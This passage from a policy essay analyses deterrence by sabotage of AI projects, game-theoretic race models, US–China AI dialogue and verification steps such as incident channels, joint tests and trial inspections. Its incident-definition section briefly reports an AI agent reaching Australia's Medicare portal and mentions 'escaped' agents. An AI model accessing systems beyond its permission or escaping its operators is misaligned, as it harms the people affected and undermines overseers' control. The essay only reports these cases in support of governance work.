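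Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, whose inspections are meant to reduce them. That is a good reply to anyone who prefers an unregulated race. It is less persuasive to anyone who prefers a treaty with a compute ceiling, because that treaty's inspectors would look for chips and large training runs, which are easier to find than breakthroughs.

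### Can sabotage stop a project?

Developers can recover from many attacks by returning to an earlier copy of their model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In exercises where players act as the American and Chinese governments, he has seen sabotage slow both sides' programmes but not yet stop one.

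Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project falls to sabotage, so it may as well try. In the second row of the penalty table, where sabotage ends the programme and the pause resumes, the attack has to succeed 54 per cent of the time to deter cheating. If the other state discovers only two-thirds of secret programmes in time, its sabotage has to work against 81 per cent of the programmes it discovers (own arithmetic). These figures assume that the cheater doesn't rebuild.

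Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A state that protects its data centres has less money for research, and one that continues despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. Delay could also help a leader that has paused. If sabotage set a cheating follower back three months, the leader would have three more months to restart.

A state could make its project harder to attack by spreading it across many sites or hiding it. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to become easier as developers need fewer central facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which gives off too much heat to hide underground easily. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stays vulnerable. But a state planning to cheat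 would have a strong incentive to break that agreement, and its rival couldn't sabotage hidden sites without finding them first.

### Could sabotage lead to war?

Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that it would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible. The RAND paper calls such threats "unilateral and coercive" and warns that bad intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and an attack on a data centre during such a crisis would add to that danger.

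Hendrycks and Khoja regard the pursuit of total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They think governments will accept this view as they come to understand what superintelligence could do. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran has no nuclear arsenal, so its case is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to sabotage.

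Some strategists are instead working on how to deter sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, covers how the United States could deter attacks on its AI assets. It calls for credible threats and clear red lines, but warns that public messages could worsen the security dilemma. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses MAIM alongside a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues to threaten retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. Both proposals borrow from nuclear deterrence, but they conflict, because if threats of retaliation made data centres safe from attack, a state could pursue superintelligence without fearing sabotage.

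### Why a worse disaster may not slow a race

MAIM relies on states fearing what a rival's project could do to them. Using a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) finds that fear of a shared catastrophe may not restrain a race at all.

Two states are close to deploying AGI, which is worth V to whichever deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, each state suffers harm D. The payoffs are:

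deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting while the rival deploys = −(1 − π)D

The expected harm, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever V is greater than I ÷ π, however large the disaster might be. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", where each state rushes to deploy a system even though it expects a net loss.

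Suppose deployment costs 10 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A state will race if the prize is worth more than 12.5. If a disaster would cost it 100, the prize would have to be worth 37.5 to justify the risk. If the disaster would cost 1,000, the prize would have to be worth 262.5, but the state would still race at 12.5 (own arithmetic). A worse disaster therefore makes the suicide region larger. (Tan's proof subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

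Tan's result depends on the assumption that waiting avoids no harm, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. The harm is then the same whether a state deploys or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, because its rival is deterred too. Waiting avoids the disaster, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

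We can relax that assumption by letting *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if this state waits. The state then races only if V is greater than [I + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)D] ÷ π:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed to start a race if disaster costs 100 | Prize needed if disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Tan's model) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
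| 0% (nuclear standoff) | 37.5 | 262.5 |

(Own arithmetic.)

Even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will wait too makes the size of the disaster matter again. This is also why higher risk can restrain states in other models. In Abraham and colleagues' model, states choose whether to cooperate before a race begins, while in Tan's they are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. In Gan's example, waiting cuts the risk from 40 to 20 per cent. A shared risk assessment might therefore change nothing by itself, but it could matter a great deal once monitoring gave each state some reason to believe the other would stop.

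As in Gan's example, the temptation grows if each state thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a state gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent, and counts a disaster as a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 20 if it deploys first and 30 if its rival does, so it would race even if the prize were worth nothing (own arithmetic). Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster (often called a warning shot) could speed up a race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

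One way to do that is to share the prize. In the example where the disaster does harm of 100, promising the loser 40 per cent of the prize would raise the racing threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, which is where deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states together (own arithmetic). But it is unclear who would make the winner keep that promise if AGI gave it the dominance Tan assumes. Tan also suggests that developers should post a deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate. To remove the problem entirely, the deposit would have to be twice the harm to each state, and Tan accepts that a deposit this large is impossible for a global catastrophe.

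Monitoring helps most early on, when it can show that neither state is close to deployment. Near the end, the follower could learn from monitoring that it is about to lose, and Tan thinks it might then deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

### Do threats of sabotage encourage openness?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would help states demand inspections. A government that feared a mistaken attack on its data centres would have a reason to let inspectors confirm that the centres were harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will accept close inspection without some pressure of this kind.

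But inspections also give a rival a list of targets. Suppose an honest state that refuses inspections has a 20 per cent chance of suffering a mistaken attack, which would do 10 units of damage. Admitting inspectors would double the damage from an attack. If it also cut the chance of an attack to 5 per cent, the expected loss would fall from 2 to 1 and the state would admit them. If it cut the chance only to 12 per cent, the expected loss would rise to 2.4 and the state would refuse (own arithmetic, with invented figures). The threat of attack therefore encourages openness only if a clean inspection lowers the chance of attack enough to outweigh the extra damage. A promise not to attack any site that inspectors have cleared might achieve this.

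A state with a secret programme would hide it from inspectors, because they would confirm its rival's suspicions. Arnold expects such a state to become more secretive and spread false information that makes it look less advanced. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar strategy for the United States, which could fortify its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) without close coordination.

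Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. The threat to respond at a red line is supposed to secure inspections, but a state can't make that threat credible without inspections to show when its rival crosses the line. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but he thinks states would resist such blackmail.

He would draw the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, but both sides could more easily tell whether the line had been crossed. The threat would then enforce chip limits close to those in the MIRI draft, and a state under suspicion could respond by letting inspectors count its chips.

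## First steps between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has agreed to limit its own development. For now, any step has to involve a small enough sacrifice that a government would take it while its rival keeps developing AI.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks on AI after meeting in Woodside, California, in 2023. A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four attendees say the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Both governments published accounts of the meeting, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found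 no substantive agreement in them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) partly blames the make-up of the delegations and calls for each side to send senior officials together with technical experts.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was probably easy to make, since a leader gains little by letting a machine start a nuclear war, and neither side could check the other's compliance. Little more followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* recounts. Trump and Xi then agreed to open a dialogue between their governments.

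Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. They took about four months to begin. In September, officials held a first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

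Later that month the two presidents met in Washington. Their governments published nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The texts set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, promise another exchange in or by November, and commit both sides to a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI, but Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't confined to systems beyond human ability. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

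In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi told him that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. These positions are partly compatible, because Trump was rejecting global rules and Xi was asking for coordination between two states. Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi planned to work on reasonable safety rules (Nieuws.nl,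 *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*). But China also wants the UN to have a central role, as its foreign ministry said in September (Yeni Şafak), while the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel.

Bessent added afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation.

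The dialogue may not have met since September, unless the presidents' own summit counts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promised November exchange to mean that summit, which lasted an hour and also covered trade, energy and Iran. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session on AI by the end of November. Their new working group on farm trade, by contrast, soon held a two-day meeting in Beijing, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

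### What each government fears

Many Chinese experts suspect that the United States wants rules that would keep it ahead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that Washington defines alone, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The economist Cui Fan thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026).

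American officials fear losing that advantage. If China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", Bessent said in September (ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). A government that believes this will want very strong evidence of danger before it slows down.

Arguments for holding talks can increase suspicion. Former American officials say the talks would teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to disclose less.

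In November the US Commerce Department added restrictions on access to advanced chips through overseas data centres. Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power there without buying the chips, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* explains. Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's H200 under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to develop its own chips.

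These restrictions make a pause look worse to China. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers. Suppose both states stopped large training runs for three years but kept adding chips. If American computing power doubled every six months and the restrictions slowed China's doubling to once a year, the United States would have 40 times as much as China when training resumed (own arithmetic, with invented growth rates).

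For the United States, the same restrictions make a pause safer. In Gan's example, an agreement can't start if the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower could catch up too quickly. But Trump has acknowledged that China will make its own chips if America won't sell them. Inspectors would then learn less from foreign sales records and would lose the records of foreign companies that had rented chips to Chinese customers.

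Capping both states' stocks of chips would answer the Chinese objection, though the United States would have to stop adding chips too. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the dialogue, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also suggests discussing them separately. Separating the topics makes sense while officials are defining what counts as an incident, but they couldn't negotiate a compute ceiling without talking about chips.

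### Six steps and how to test them

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information, set notification rules and review incidents. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a forum in which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. The sequence below adds equipment tests, inspections and limits.

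| Step | Test of success | What a state loses if its rival cheats | What the step shows about intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define an incident | Both sides classify the same past cases alike | Time | Almost nothing |
| Set notification thresholds | Warnings arrive on time and cover incidents that later become public | It has admitted its own failures and learned little | Whether the rival will admit embarrassing failures |
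| Exchange testing methods | Both get similar scores for the same public model | The rival can train models to pass its tests | Whether the rival takes testing seriously |
| Test verification equipment together | Engineers from both sides fail to hide a training run from it | It relies on a device that the rival can defeat | Little until the rival installs the device |
| Hold a trial inspection | Inspectors find a discrepancy that a referee has planted | Secrets about one site | A good deal, if the inspectors choose the site |
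| Agree on limits | Both comply even when it disrupts their plans | Possibly its strategic position | The most, because compliance is costly |

The two governments could start the first four steps now, since none of them restricts development. Trial inspections would be harder to agree on, and neither government currently accepts binding limits.

### Definitions, warnings and tests

The September agreement doesn't define an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, which would cover many near misses. If the two governments counted only intrusions across a border, the channel would cover the OpenAI agent that reached Australia's Medicare portal but not the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies.

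*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents and found areas of strong and moderate overlap. Liu Chong's proposal begins with an agreed definition. To test a definition, each side could secretly classify the same 20 past cases as meeting it or not, and then the two could compare answers. If both guessed at random, they would agree on at least 17 cases only about once in 800 attempts (own arithmetic).

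The channel itself needs a deadline and someone to answer. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times after setting it up in the 1960s, according to War on the Rocks. The United States and China announced a presidential phone link in 1998, but ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* warns that such mechanisms can go unused, as happened when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023. China has also suspended talks during political crises, including military and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Unannounced practice calls would show whether anyone answers. The two governments could also promise to keep the channel open when other talks stop.

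Even with a working phone line, a government has a reason not to report an escaped agent, because the report would also reveal something about the agent's abilities. Journalists and companies can expose some omissions. Suppose five serious incidents in one country become public in a year. A government that reports 90 per cent of incidents has a 59 per cent chance of having reported all five, compared with 3 per cent for one that reports half (own arithmetic).

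Testing methods are a promising first subject because experts in both countries now work on extreme risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting there. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said their results were similar to his company's. Reporting is less consistent across China's industry. Only five of ten leading developers reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia published in Jewish World Review.

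The two governments could begin by testing a model that anyone can download, so neither would have to reveal its own. As in the American and British tests with Singapore, the two sides' scores would probably differ unless they agreed on the set-up in advance.

### Equipment, inspections and limits

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is most useful as a request for verification tools, because neither the United States nor China can match the other's pace without checking what the other is doing. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to take up the idea in their September dialogue. The terms the governments published cover an exchange of views and an incident channel, but don't mention verification equipment or funding to develop it.

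A joint test could begin with a prototype of the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose. Engineers from both countries would try to hide training runs from it. If the gateway caught all 20 of 20 hidden runs, it might still miss as many as 14 per cent of such runs. It would have to catch 59 in a row to give 95 per cent confidence that it missed fewer than 5 per cent (own arithmetic). The engineers might also find a weakness and keep it secret for their government to use later. Paying independent teams for each weakness they find would make it harder to keep one secret.

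In a trial inspection, each government could list ten declared data centres and let the other choose one. A referee would first arrange a small discrepancy for the inspectors to find, such as a job missing from the log. If they missed it, the two sides could improve the method before anything important depended on it.

A trial would also reveal more about intentions than joining talks does. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the follower would keep a future agreement. If all states that planned to comply and 95 per cent of those that planned to cheat would join the talks, joining would raise the leader's estimate only to 51 per cent. If 80 per cent of the compliant states and 30 per cent of the cheaters would let a rival choose the inspection site, agreeing to that would raise the estimate to 73 per cent. A second, independent step that was equally informative would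 raise it to 88 per cent, above the 85 per cent confidence that a state needs before it should pause in Gan's example, with a 36 per cent risk from a lone programme (own arithmetic, with invented acceptance rates).

A first limit could last six months and ban only the largest training runs. If it were set above anything either state had planned, it would be easy to sign, but complying would prove very little. Delaying a planned run would be more convincing, but also more dangerous for the complying state if its rival cheated. In Gan's example, the complying state's payoff would then fall from 2.5 to 0.6 if it did not respond.

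### Countries outside the dialogue

The United States and China can't control the supply of AI chips by themselves, because it also depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, opposes an American bill that would further restrict exports of chip-making equipment to China and says such decisions belong to his country. He and his Chinese counterpart also issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The United States therefore can't assume the Netherlands will enforce a deal with China that it didn't help negotiate.

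Countries that host data centres matter because American and Chinese companies could move large training runs there if the United States and China limited training only on their own territory. The November chip restrictions partly address this problem, but only for Chinese customers. On 20 November Trump said he would stop American companies from building data centres overseas, but admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). Such a ban would keep more American computing power in the United States, where inspectors would need only Washington's permission. But host countries that still wanted data centres might turn to Chinese suppliers.

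Before any treaty exists, the Netherlands and Taiwan could preserve sales records that inspectors might later need, and Singapore could plausibly host joint tests of equipment. Singapore already tests models with American and British institutes.

### Building trust or buying time

Supporters of small steps point out that the two sides are closer than they were in Geneva. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that American researchers who visited China in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control found a basis for structured talks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Godek and Elmgren say the two governments can sustain a dialogue if its scope is narrow, its meetings are regular and both see some value in it.

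Even unofficial contacts can help bring about official talks. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought experts together since 2019, and that their discussions helped lead to the Geneva meeting. Officials who have spent a year comparing test results would also be better prepared to negotiate quickly after a serious accident.

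Sceptics can answer that seven years of such contacts have produced no limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that endorsement by leaders yields only "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Talks can also let both governments look responsible while their companies keep developing AI. US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and says it "can't wait until 2027".

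The sceptics' best argument is that the sequence is too slow. At one step every six months, it would take three years. If better methods kept cutting the computing required to a third each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then allow what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today (own arithmetic). Many more chips would also be in use, some in unrecorded locations.

The two governments could save much of that time by running the first four steps at the same time, with a public deadline for each. Engineers can test equipment while diplomats negotiate definitions. The incident channel is the easiest place to start because both presidents have already agreed to it. If they leave Miami without naming a start date for the channel and the officials who will answer it, the sceptics will have a stronger case.
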